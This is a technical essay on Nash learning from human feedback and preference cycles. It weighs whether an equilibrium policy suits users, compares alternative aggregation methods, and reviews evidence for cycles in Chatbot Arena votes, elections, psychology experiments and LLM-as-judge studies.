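This contest comes close to meeting the conditions under which mixing protects a player. The rival party chooses its own platform, gains what the first party loses, and can adapt between elections, although it can learn little from a handful of elections about the probabilities behind the first party's choices. Mixing fails if the rival can wait to see the chosen platform and then announce one that beats it. It is unnecessary against platforms that the rival could never credibly adopt. Even when every condition holds, the mixture protects the parties. A party's wish to be unpredictable gives the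 voters, who are the judges, no reason to want a platform chosen at random.

Developers of language models compete in a similar way on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Each vote for one model is a vote against another. Rival developers choose how their own models respond, and can study a released model's answers and train a new model to beat it. They can copy the tone or length of its answers fairly easily, but perhaps not its abilities. The conditions under which an equilibrium policy protects a developer are therefore largely met, although rivals need a new model, or at least a new round of training, to adapt.

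However, Chatbot Arena's scoring gives a developer who wants first place a reason to exploit the styles rivals currently use. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, so a model's rank depends on its average result against the other models. Suppose three styles of answer form the symmetric cycle, and half the opponents a model meets use style A, a quarter use B and a quarter use C. A model that always uses C wins 54% of its votes, while the equilibrium mixture wins exactly 50%. The mixture is the better choice only for a developer who expects rivals to respond before it can benefit from that advantage.

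The users who vote on Chatbot Arena have their own stake in how its leaderboard counts their votes. Gölz and colleagues apply their results for RLHF to the leaderboard, defining a model's usability as the average utility of its answers over users and tasks. For large β, another model on the list can be about β times as usable as the top-ranked one. The ranking also depends on which models are compared with each other, and Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues suggest testing whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would identify the most usable models more reliably.

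## The case that the machinery is borrowed without its reason

Outside leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, hardly anyone studies a language model's answers in order to submit something that beats them. NLHF therefore seems to borrow a solution that made sense in contests because they have such opponents. On this view, a remedy for a cycle in human preferences should address whatever caused the cycle.

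Two papers make parts of this objection. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the game's worst-case objective "intrinsically more pessimistic" than reward-based training and doubt that it is always appropriate for fine-tuning. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, argue that the right response to disagreement depends on its source. Neither paper argues that the model has no opponent. That claim is an inference from the conditions under which mixing protects a player.

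### Exploitability without a victim

In the symmetric cycle, a model that always answers A has an exploitability of 1/6, because an opponent who always answered C would win two thirds of the time. A poker player with a weakness of that size would lose money to an opponent who exploited it, but a model in a conversation has no such opponent. Two thirds of people would have preferred C to A, which may be a reason to give them C but isn't a reason to be unpredictable.

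Some users adapt to a model and want it to fail, such as people who study its refusals and reword their requests to extract dangerous instructions. But these users choose the prompts, whereas in the preference game the prompt is fixed and the opponent chooses only a rival response. An equilibrium policy therefore gives no particular protection against them.

The objection applies only to the claim that a policy is better because no other policy could exploit it.

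### What pessimism costs

The game scores a policy by its result against the most damaging opponent, even if that opponent never appears. In the earlier population of 40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, 65% prefer A to B, 75% B to C and 60% C to A. The equilibrium policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. If the developer's current model answers A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, a new model that always answers B would beat it in 62% of comparisons. The equilibrium policy would win exactly 50%, which is no improvement by win rate, because an equilibrium that uses all three responses ties with every mixture of them.

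A defender can point out that the model that always answers B would lose to A by 65% to 35%, which matters if the developer doesn't know which alternative is relevant. In Gölz and colleagues' guarantee about average utility, for example, the opponent stands in for the best policy, which nobody has identified. So the worst case can matter even without a rival. The reason for caution is then the developer's ignorance, and it weakens as the developer learns more about what people value.

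### Who a money pump harms

Cyclic preferences can make a person exploitable. Suppose a customer prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, and an editing service charges a dollar for each replacement. The customer starts with B, pays to switch to A, then to C, then back to B, and has spent three dollars to end up with the same draft.

The money pump exploits the person whose preferences are cyclic. In the preference game, that person is the judge, and the players are policies. An equilibrium policy ensures that no other policy wins more than half of the judge's votes against it, but it does not limit what the judge pays. Choosing the first draft at random would not have saved the customer any money. Brandl and Brandt's answer to the money pump is for the customer, rather than the policies, to choose the best lottery once and keep the result.

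An aggregation cycle doesn't expose anyone to this trick. Each person has a consistent ranking and stops paying on reaching their favourite.

### Remedies that follow the cause

Saravanan and colleagues turn the idea of matching the remedy to the cause into a decision rule with three actions, none of which involves an opponent. If many people have no strict preference between two responses, the developer should ask further questions or let the model abstain. If people hold stable but opposing preferences, the developer should personalise. If neither applies, the disagreement is mostly random variation, and the developer can average it out.

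For aggregation cycles, personalisation means finding the groups whose rankings were pooled. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this without asking annotators which group they belong to:

1. Make several copies of the starting model, one for each supposed type of person.
2. For each annotator, calculate how well each copy explains that annotator's choices, and convert the results into probabilities of belonging to each type.
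3. Train every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

They trained the models on 1,500 simulated users and tested them on another 400. The users' answers followed opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The best copy for each country put wider margins between preferred and rejected answers than a single model trained on everyone did. It was more accurate for Britain and Pakistan but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, so separating people brought little gain in predicting which answer they would choose.

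Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the same idea to the choices of language models. They asked seven models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. They fitted both a single Bradley-Terry ranking and a mixture of up to five, and tested both on held-out pairs. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as the single ranking. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, with little or no gain on jokes and populations.

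Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas as a mixture of three rankings. One, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protects people of high status such as doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. This fits the view that pooled data hide several coherent sets of values. However, the mixture assigns rankings to comparisons, not to people, so the weights don't show how many people hold each view.

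The factual tasks suggest that not every extra ranking reflects a set of values. City populations have one correct order, yet fitting the answers of four of the seven models required more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items, for which the remedy is to correct the facts. They acknowledge that no evidence from outside the fitted model has yet confirmed the rankings.

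Their evidence against a single ranking is also weaker than evidence of majority cycles. They test whether, when i usually beats j and j usually beats k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Xing's table of ranked majorities fails that test, since B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C only 60%, although a single ranking judged with uneven attention produced it. Failing the test therefore rules out a single ranking only if the same kind of noise affects every comparison.

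When the cycle is in one person's preferences, the developer should ask instead what changed between one comparison and the next. If accuracy decided the first choice and brevity the second, the developer can have annotators rate the two separately, or show them one response at a time so that they value it as a whole. The model can also ask what the answer is for. These suggestions extrapolate from psychologists' experiments with gambles and job applicants. Chidambaram and colleagues also note that ratings on several attributes cost more than simple choices, and that developers have to pick the attributes before they know which ones matter.

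The remedy for measurement faults is better labels where the current ones mislead, and a game can help find those places. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train several preference models on human comparisons and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. One language model writes a response, and a second writes an alternative meant to make the preference models disagree as much as possible. The first learns to write responses that leave little room for such disagreement. Annotators can then judge the resulting pairs. In small experiments with a simulated source of true preferences, the two trained language models found more comparisons on which the averaged preference models reversed a clear preference.

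In this case the opponent has a real counterpart, the language model being trained. It adapts to its preference model and will exploit any error that raises its reward, so developers have reason to look for the errors first. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that this search can miss errors that all the preference models share. If annotators consistently favour long answers, for example, every preference model trained on their labels may inherit that bias.

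### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Remedies that depend on the cause are of little use to a developer who can't identify the cause. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one choice between two responses from each person is not enough to identify types of people, even with infinitely many people. In their proof, half the population has one set of scores and the other half has exactly the opposite scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the first half chooses a response 80% of the time, the other half chooses it 20% of the time, so every comparison splits evenly, just as it would in a population with no preferences.

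Any two opposed groups of equal size cancel out in the same way, so the problem can arise without a perfectly divided population. It even affects the human rankings that Chawla and colleagues found. If the second ranking were the exact reverse of the first, its 26% would cancel 26 points of the first ranking's 59%. The same preference table would then arise if 33% of comparisons followed the first ranking, 15% followed the third and 52% were coin tosses.

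Chidambaram and colleagues solve this by offering three responses instead of two. Suppose half the people give three responses scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. When each person picks one, the middle response gets only 12% of the choices, because each half has a favourite at one end. If everyone were indifferent, it would get 33%. An econometric theorem from 2012 shows that such choices reveal the full distribution of types, provided that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough.

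The improvement was modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice per user. When users chose between two options, the method's accuracy for the opposed personalities was 52% and 55%. With three options, it was 58% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with each user's true personality reached 76% and 77%. Many varied two-way comparisons from each person would also identify types, but more complex reward models require more comparisons. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) separated two annotators in a small example without knowing who gave which label, but the same approach failed at a larger scale.

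Saravanan and colleagues ask what a single even split can mean. Everyone may choose at random each time, half may firmly prefer each response, or everyone may be indifferent and toss a coin because the form demands an answer. Anonymous two-way labels are identical in all three cases. An option to abstain reveals the indifference, and asking the same people twice reveals the firm disagreement, by the formula

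persistent disagreement = 2 × (how often different people disagree − how often people disagree with themselves)

In the symmetric cycle, two different judges disagree about A and B 44% of the time. If the judges are three people with fixed rankings, they never contradict themselves when a comparison is repeated, and persistent disagreement is 0.89. If every judge instead decides each comparison using a randomly chosen attribute, they also contradict themselves 44% of the time, and persistent disagreement is zero. Repeating one comparison doesn't replace asking the same person about all three pairs, because someone who always counts attributes also gives the same answer every time.

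The limit therefore comes from how developers collect data, and they can change that by recording who gave each label and repeating some questions. Doing so for every comparison would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 ordinary labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with an option to abstain, whereas developers usually buy a single label. A more realistic plan is to study a small set of prompts closely and use the results to decide how to treat the rest.

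### When one model has to serve everyone

Even a developer who identifies the groups may be unable to give each one a different response. A public notice has one text, and a chatbot has to answer a new user before it has any information about them. Some rule must then combine the groups' preferences, and the equilibrium policy is one candidate. But a developer who knows the groups has more information than the preference table contains.

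According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a single policy serves different types of user best if it maximises their average reward, but developers cannot learn this average from anonymous comparisons. Even a little information about the annotators improves the result. In the earlier population of 40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, if everyone values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 1/2 and their last at 0, the average values of A, B and C are 0.525, 0.55 and 0.425. A policy that maximises average reward therefore always answers B.

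Chidambaram and colleagues prefer a rule based on regret, which is how much worse off a group is than under its own ideal policy. Their method minimizes the largest regret of any group. In the example, it gives each response a third of the time, whatever the groups' sizes, and every group has a regret of 1/2. In their poll experiment, the largest regret of any country was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone's comparisons.

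### Revising an answer instead of playing a rival

Two other methods use the full preference table, as NLHF does, but don't have the players move simultaneously. Koriyama and Liang start from the observation that people usually improve an answer by revising it. Their method, Markov chain from human feedback, takes the current response x and draws the next response y with probability

P(x → y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( U(x, y) )

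where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. If U is the log odds, each possible next response is weighted by its odds of beating the current one. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and the current response is A. Staying with A has a weight of 1, moving to B has 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, and moving to C has 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The next response is therefore A 33% of the time, B 18% and C 49%.

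To update the whole policy, the method applies this step to every response the policy might give and adds up the results:

new π(y) = Σₓ π(x) · P(x → y)

Koriyama and Liang prove that repeating the update leads to one stable policy. In the symmetric cycle with an even reference policy, that policy gives each response a third of the time, as the equilibrium does. In the 40/35/25 population, it gives A 37%, B 35% and C 28%. With the same payoffs and a KL penalty of strength 1, the preference game gives each response a share within about one percentage point of these. Koriyama and Liang also prove that the two methods nearly coincide whenever preferences are close to fitting a single set of scores.

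So a developer can reach much the same policy without imagining an adversary. This avoids the justification that Koriyama and Liang doubt, but it doesn't provide a new reason to give people this particular mixture. They leave open which fairness conditions from voting theory the chain satisfies, and they have not yet built a practical version for language models.

Stackelberg learning from human feedback, which Pásztor and colleagues propose, keeps two players but lets one see the other's move. The Leader gives a response y, and the Follower reads it and gives a response y′ that judges should prefer. Without the penalties for straying from the reference policies, the objective is

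max over Leader π, min over Follower ω, of the average of P(y ≻ y′)

Each training step adjusts the Leader's policy to raise this average and the Follower's to lower it. The Follower takes larger steps so that it keeps up with the Leader. In practice, one language model plays both roles, and when it acts as the Follower it is also asked to improve the previous answer.

In the 40/35/25 population, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The Leader then wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always chooses A, the favourite of the largest group. Mixing responses would not help the Leader, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. In the symmetric cycle, the three responses are equally good for the Leader. Pásztor and colleagues consider a definite answer an advantage over the equilibrium policy when users need consistency.

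They also argue that the Follower helps a user who asks for another try. In the symmetric cycle, a user with a fixed favourite finds it within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. With independent draws from the even mixture, the chances are 56% within two tries and 70% within three. Koriyama and Liang calculate that the Follower reduces the average search from three tries to two. But drawing from the even mixture without repeating an answer would also take two tries on average, so the benefit in this example comes from not repeating answers rather than from following the cycle.

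In an experiment with a small language model, a preference model favoured the Follower's revisions over the Leader's first answers in 60.5% of comparisons, while the Leader and a model trained with NLHF tied. With a larger model, the Follower scored 62% on a test of following exact instructions and the Leader scored 72%, so revision can make an answer more appealing but also make it follow instructions less closely.

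Stackelberg learning only partly answers the objection. The Follower does something users want, since people do ask for better answers. But the Leader still prepares for the worst possible reply, and its best guarantee in the example is 40%, below the equilibrium policy's 50%. The Follower can also act as a money pump. A person whose own preferences are cyclic would accept every revision and return to the first answer after three revisions, while someone with a fixed ranking would stop at their favourite.

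The methods give different answers for the 40/35/25 population, and the last column uses the assumed values of 1, 1/2 and 0:

| Method | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium policy, no penalty** | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.50 |
| **Highest average reward** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.55 |
| **Smallest maximum regret** | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| **Markov chain** | 37% | 35% | 28% | 0.51 |
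| **Stackelberg Leader** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |

Changing the method moves the average value by at most 0.05, while giving each group its own favourite would raise it to 1. So when a cycle comes from pooling people, a developer who can tell users apart would gain far more by giving each group its favourite than by choosing the best method for combining their preferences.

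## Which cycles the data contain, and how large they are

If there are no exact ties and no KL penalty, an equilibrium policy mixes its answers only when no response beats all the others. A cycle among poor responses doesn't affect the policy, and circulation without a majority cycle means only that Bradley-Terry scores don't fit the preferences exactly. The game's value as a remedy for cycles therefore depends on how often the best responses to a prompt form a majority cycle. Direct measurements of this are hard to find, and most of the evidence concerns random rankings, whole chatbots, gambles, political candidates or the judgements of machines.

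### Why random rankings almost always contain a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle somewhere is almost certain when there are enough responses. They assume that at least three judges each rank all n responses consistently, and that each judge's ranking is an independent random draw. In the simplest version of the result, every possible ranking is equally likely. The probability that the majorities contain a cycle is then at least

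1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

If three judges rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is one in 18, because 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. A larger set of responses can be split into separate groups of three, each with an independent one-in-18 chance of being a cycle. With 64 responses there are 21 groups, and the chance that at least one is a cycle is 70%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true probabilities of a cycle are higher, because these groups include only a small fraction of the possible triples.

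Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every cycle of more than three items contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect whether there are any cycles. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Real responses differ in quality, so Liu and colleagues also prove a version in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Each response has a positive weight. A judge picks the top response with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. A cycle still becomes almost certain as n grows if the weights stay between fixed limits.

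The second version implies less about human preferences than it seems to. If A has weight a and B has weight b, a randomly drawn judge ranks A above B with probability a/(a + b). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A large population of such judges has no majority cycles, and scores fit its preferences perfectly. Cycles appear in the theorem because it uses the majorities of a fixed panel. If A has twice the weight of B, most judges on a panel of three will prefer B 26% of the time, but on a panel of 101 this happens less than 0.1% of the time. With enough responses, some will always be too close in weight for a panel of a given size to rank reliably. But for any set of responses with different weights, adding judges removes the cycles.

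A cycle somewhere is also not the same as a cycle at the top. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four responses:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **B** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **C** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **D** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but D beats all three, the equilibrium policy always answers D, as it would if A, B and C had a clear order.

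Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner like D also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, though much more slowly than cycles become likely. With three judges, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. With many judges, it falls at a rate closer to 1/n. If three judges rank 64 responses at random, a Condorcet winner exists about a third of the time. At least 73.8% of the samples of 64 responses in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* had one, so those preferences were much more orderly than random rankings.

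### Circulation in votes on chatbots

To test real data for cycles, researchers need comparisons that form loops. Most prompts in an ordinary training set have only one pair of responses, which can't form a loop. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test for comparisons with numerical outcomes. The test finds the best-fitting scores, then adds up the squared differences between observed and fitted results, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. If the compared pairs contain no loop, this total is zero whatever people prefer.

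A cycle can also be hard to detect when there are many items. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the test can detect a cyclic part only if its average squared size per pair, multiplied by the number of items, doesn't shrink towards zero as items are added. A single cycle of three among K items involves only three of roughly K²/2 pairs, so this product shrinks in proportion to 1/K. An overall test of a large table will therefore miss an isolated cycle, and researchers can find it only by examining those three items.

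Chatbot Arena users compare models often enough for the compared pairs to form many loops, so researchers have mostly looked for cycles among models instead of among responses. Xing began with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 pairs each close a loop.

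Some circulation will appear by chance even if scores describe the voters perfectly. Xing therefore measured how much of the variation in log odds was cyclic and compared it with simulations:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes.
2. Use the scores to simulate new votes, with the same number for each pair as in the real data.
3. Measure the cyclic share of the simulated log odds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 2,000 simulated datasets.

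The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. In the real votes it was 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Xing therefore rejects the hypothesis that one score per model accounts for the votes.

However, the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. For nearly even pairs, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the predicted win rates are typically off by about two percentage points. In the symmetric cycle, where scores predict an even split but the true majority is two thirds, the loss is 0.082 bits, more than 60 times the corrected loss.

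The result remains significant when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it also depends on how Xing treats ties. If ties count as half a win for each model, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are included too. Xing suggests that many uninformative votes dilute the effect.

Rejecting scores doesn't establish a majority cycle, since the table with ranked majorities would also fail this test. In the Arena votes, the largest circulation around any loop of three is about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many loops Xing examined. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so even a clear cycle among models could arise without cyclic preferences over the responses to any one prompt.

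### Near-copies and decisive votes

A more specific pattern in the Arena votes produces circulation without a majority cycle. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that two versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses. People comparing them have to judge by the few differences, so the better version should win more often than its overall score implies. For example, Llama 3 70B wins 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%.

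To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiply each difference in scores by a number k:

log odds of A over B = k · [ r(A) − r(B) ]

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it separately for each kind of relationship. Their main dataset contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 1.14 million votes. They repeated the analysis on a much smaller set of votes from April to July 2025.

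| Relationship between the models | k, 2023–2024 | k, 2025 | What a predicted 60% win rate becomes, using the 2023–2024 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 | 63.5% |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 | 62.5% |
| Same developer, different generations | 1.12 | 1.17 | 61.2% |

Differences in k, like uneven attention, can create circulation but never a majority cycle. The circulation they create is also modest. For the two Llama models, the direct and implied log odds differ by about 0.19, whereas the circulation of the symmetric cycle is 2.08.

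In Xing's results, the loops with the most circulation also tended to involve closely related versions, which fits this pattern. But the pattern counts against Xing's explanation that voters have limited attention. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, votes between them should be closer to even. Voters do call more ties between versions of one model (44%, compared with 35% for unrelated models), but their remaining votes are more decisive than the scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell whether this happens within each person's comparison or because people disagree about qualities that related models share.

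They also tested whether a model that can represent cycles predicts new votes better than scores do, as it should if cycles among chatbots were large and stable. Overall, the model reduced prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and it did worse than scores on pairs of chatbots that were missing from its training data.

There is less evidence about single responses. Two samples from one language model are also near-copies, so the same effect could distort reward models. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimate k at 1.17 when the same model wrote both summaries, but the effect doesn't hold up in the training portion of that dataset alone.

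### A cycle among weak chatbots

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found a majority cycle in an early Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations with 20 models. They repeatedly removed the models in the equilibrium, as Czarnecki and colleagues did with strategies in Nash clustering.

For 15 of the 20 models, the procedure removed one model on its own, with no need to mix. GPT-4 beat all the others, Claude beat all except GPT-4, and the next three models followed in the same way. Two models in the upper half tied. The only cycle involved the models that ranked 12th to 14th:

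| Winner | Loser | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt4all-13b-snoozy | RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 2 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | chatglm-6b | 20 |
| chatglm-6b | gpt4all-13b-snoozy | 2 |

Each of the two close comparisons was decided by two votes, so one voter switching sides would have made it a tie. The cycle is below the top, as expected under the spinning-top hypothesis, but leads this small could easily be chance.

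The equilibrium gives gpt4all-13b-snoozy 83% of the weight and the other two models about 8% each, because only the comparison between those two produced a clear winner. With so few votes, this mixture may reflect the sample more than what people prefer.

### Cycles in one person's choices

Psychologists can test for individual cycles more directly, because they can ask one person about every pair more than once. Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test and selected eight who seemed likely to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Each of the eight then chose between every pair 20 times. Most tended to choose in the cycle that ignoring small differences would produce.

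Someone who is indifferent will often choose one gamble 11 or 12 times out of 20, so a cycle in the raw counts is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, corrected Tversky's statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students.

*Transitivity of preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, tests whether people have consistent rankings that change between occasions. If they do, each person's choice frequencies must obey the same limit of 2 as those of a group of consistent people. The researchers collected 20 choices per pair from each of 18 people and found that nearly everyone's frequencies were compatible with changing but consistent rankings.

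This limit is generous, because a person could choose in a cycle in a third of sessions and still stay within it. In *Testing mixture models of transitive preference*, Birnbaum (2011) therefore argued that researchers should study the whole pattern of a person's answers, not how often the person chose each option in a pair. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested 136 people this way in *Testing transitivity of preferences in individuals using linked designs* and found very few systematic violations. Only one person had cycles in two designs that fit a single rule for ignoring small differences.

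Cycles can be more common when the options are designed to produce them, as May's marriage candidates were. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found systematic cycles with lotteries built on the same principle as Gardner's dice. Ordinary samples from a language model aren't designed this way, so these results are a poor guide to how often annotators have cyclic preferences. The experiments also don't show that annotators are consistent, since long answers differ in many more ways than two-part gambles do.

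### Cycles in elections

Elections provide the best evidence on cycles that come from pooling people who disagree. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed studies of 265 elections and found a majority cycle in 25 of them, or 9.4%. This may be an overestimate, because an election with a cycle is more likely to be studied. *Modeling the outcomes of vote-casting in actual elections* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2012) examined 883 three-candidate contests drawn from ranked ballots and found cycles in 0.7%.

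Liu and colleagues cite one real case as evidence that preferences can be cyclic, a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. Kurrild-Klitgaard reported it in 2001 as a rare example of a cycle in a large electorate.

Polls with fewer voters are much more likely to have no Condorcet winner. *The frequency of Condorcet winners in real non-political elections* (Myers, 2024) analysed more than 10,000 polls from an online voting service and found no Condorcet winner in about 17% of those with at least 10 voters, compared with about 2% of those with at least 100. Small panels therefore often lack a clear winner in practice, as they do in the theorem about random rankings. Developers who buy a single label per comparison have the smallest possible panel.

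The rate of cycles in elections doesn't carry over directly to language models. An election usually has a handful of candidates with well-known differences, whereas a model can produce hundreds of responses of nearly equal quality, and cycles are most likely among near-equals. But for many prompts, people broadly agree on which answers are good, so the opposing rankings that a cycle requires are less common.

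### Cycles in the judgements of machines

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, and they can cheaply ask a model about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction in a standard set, the judge compared the answers of three chatbots, two at a time. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They chose sets of chatbots with large or small gaps in overall performance and counted how often the judgements violated transitivity:

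| Gap between first and second chatbot | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair of three chatbots would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of preferences are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was not far from this. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo was more reliable, and its violations of transitivity were most common when all three chatbots were about equally good.

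The order of the answers explains only some of the transitivity violations. GPT-4-Turbo still made them on some instructions where its preferences were the same in both orders. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of violations. Allowing it to declare ties also increased them.

Once they averaged over instructions, Xu and colleagues no longer found majority cycles among 20 chatbots when each pair appeared in both orders, although they found a few when they assigned the order at random. The Arena results therefore can't rule out cycles on individual prompts, because a leaderboard could be perfectly ordered while many prompts have no Condorcet winner.

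*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports similar rates for three other judges on long answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. The test applies only when a judge's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge choosing at random would fail half the time.

Although these questions come from a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences, the violation rates don't measure cycles in those preferences. The three judges agreed with the human choices only 68% to 69% of the time, and two of them became less accurate when the order of the answers changed. The human labels for answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, one of the main sources, also can't form cycles. The dataset treats a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, so these labels follow a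 single ranking even if the readers who voted had cyclic preferences.

Cycles in machine labels matter when developers train on those labels, but a developer who finds them has reason to improve the judge before treating them as preferences that a policy should respect. Datasets with deliberately added cycles can be used to test whether a method handles cycles, but not to estimate how common cycles are.

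### What a direct test would require

A direct test would ask identified annotators to compare all three pairs in the same triples of responses more than once. The responses should be among the best a trained model produces, because only cycles among those responses change the equilibrium. Annotators should see each pair in both orders and be able to call a tie, since order effects and forced choices can distort the results.

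Comparisons must be repeated because careless answers can look like cyclic preferences. Suppose an annotator has a consistent ranking of three responses but picks the better one in each pair only 75% of the time. One round of comparisons will then produce a cycle 19% of the time. The same cycle will appear in two rounds about 2% of the time, whereas someone whose cycle comes from always counting attributes will repeat it in every round.

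Xing's simulations assume that Bradley-Terry scores are correct, so any circulation can lead to a rejection, even when a group's majorities follow a ranking. To establish a majority cycle, researchers would have to rule out every such ranking by showing that all three links in the cycle are above one half. For an 80% chance of success, this takes roughly 80 annotators per triple if each true majority is two thirds, and more than 900 if each is 55%. Researchers who search many triples for likely cycles would also need to confirm them with new annotators, because some will appear by chance.

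The main result would be the share of prompts whose best responses have no Condorcet winner. With the annotators' identities, one could then count how many of the remaining cycles come from disagreement between people who are each consistent, and how many come from people whose own choices are cyclic.

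## What a randomised answer does for the people who receive it

A chatbot's user isn't trying to counter the model's next response, so the model doesn't need to be unpredictable the way a rock-paper-scissors player does. The user receives one response, usually without knowing that the model might have given another. If the equilibrium policy suits users when preferences form a cycle, it must be because of the probability it gives each response.

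### Where the weights come from

Suppose 45% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The majority margins are 40, 50 and 10 percentage points.

The equilibrium mixture has to break even against an opponent who always gives the same response. A beats B by 40 points and loses to C by 10, so to break even against A the mixture needs four times as much C as B. B beats C by 50 points and loses to A by 40, so to break even against B it needs five parts of A for every four of C. The mixture is therefore 50% A, 10% B and 40% C, and it also breaks even against C.

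The weights follow the earlier rule for uneven cycles of three, with each response's weight proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Response | People who rank it first | Contest it is not in | Margin | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 45% | B against C | 50 points | 50% |
| **B** | 30% | C against A | 10 points | 10% |
| **C** | 25% | A against B | 40 points | 40% |

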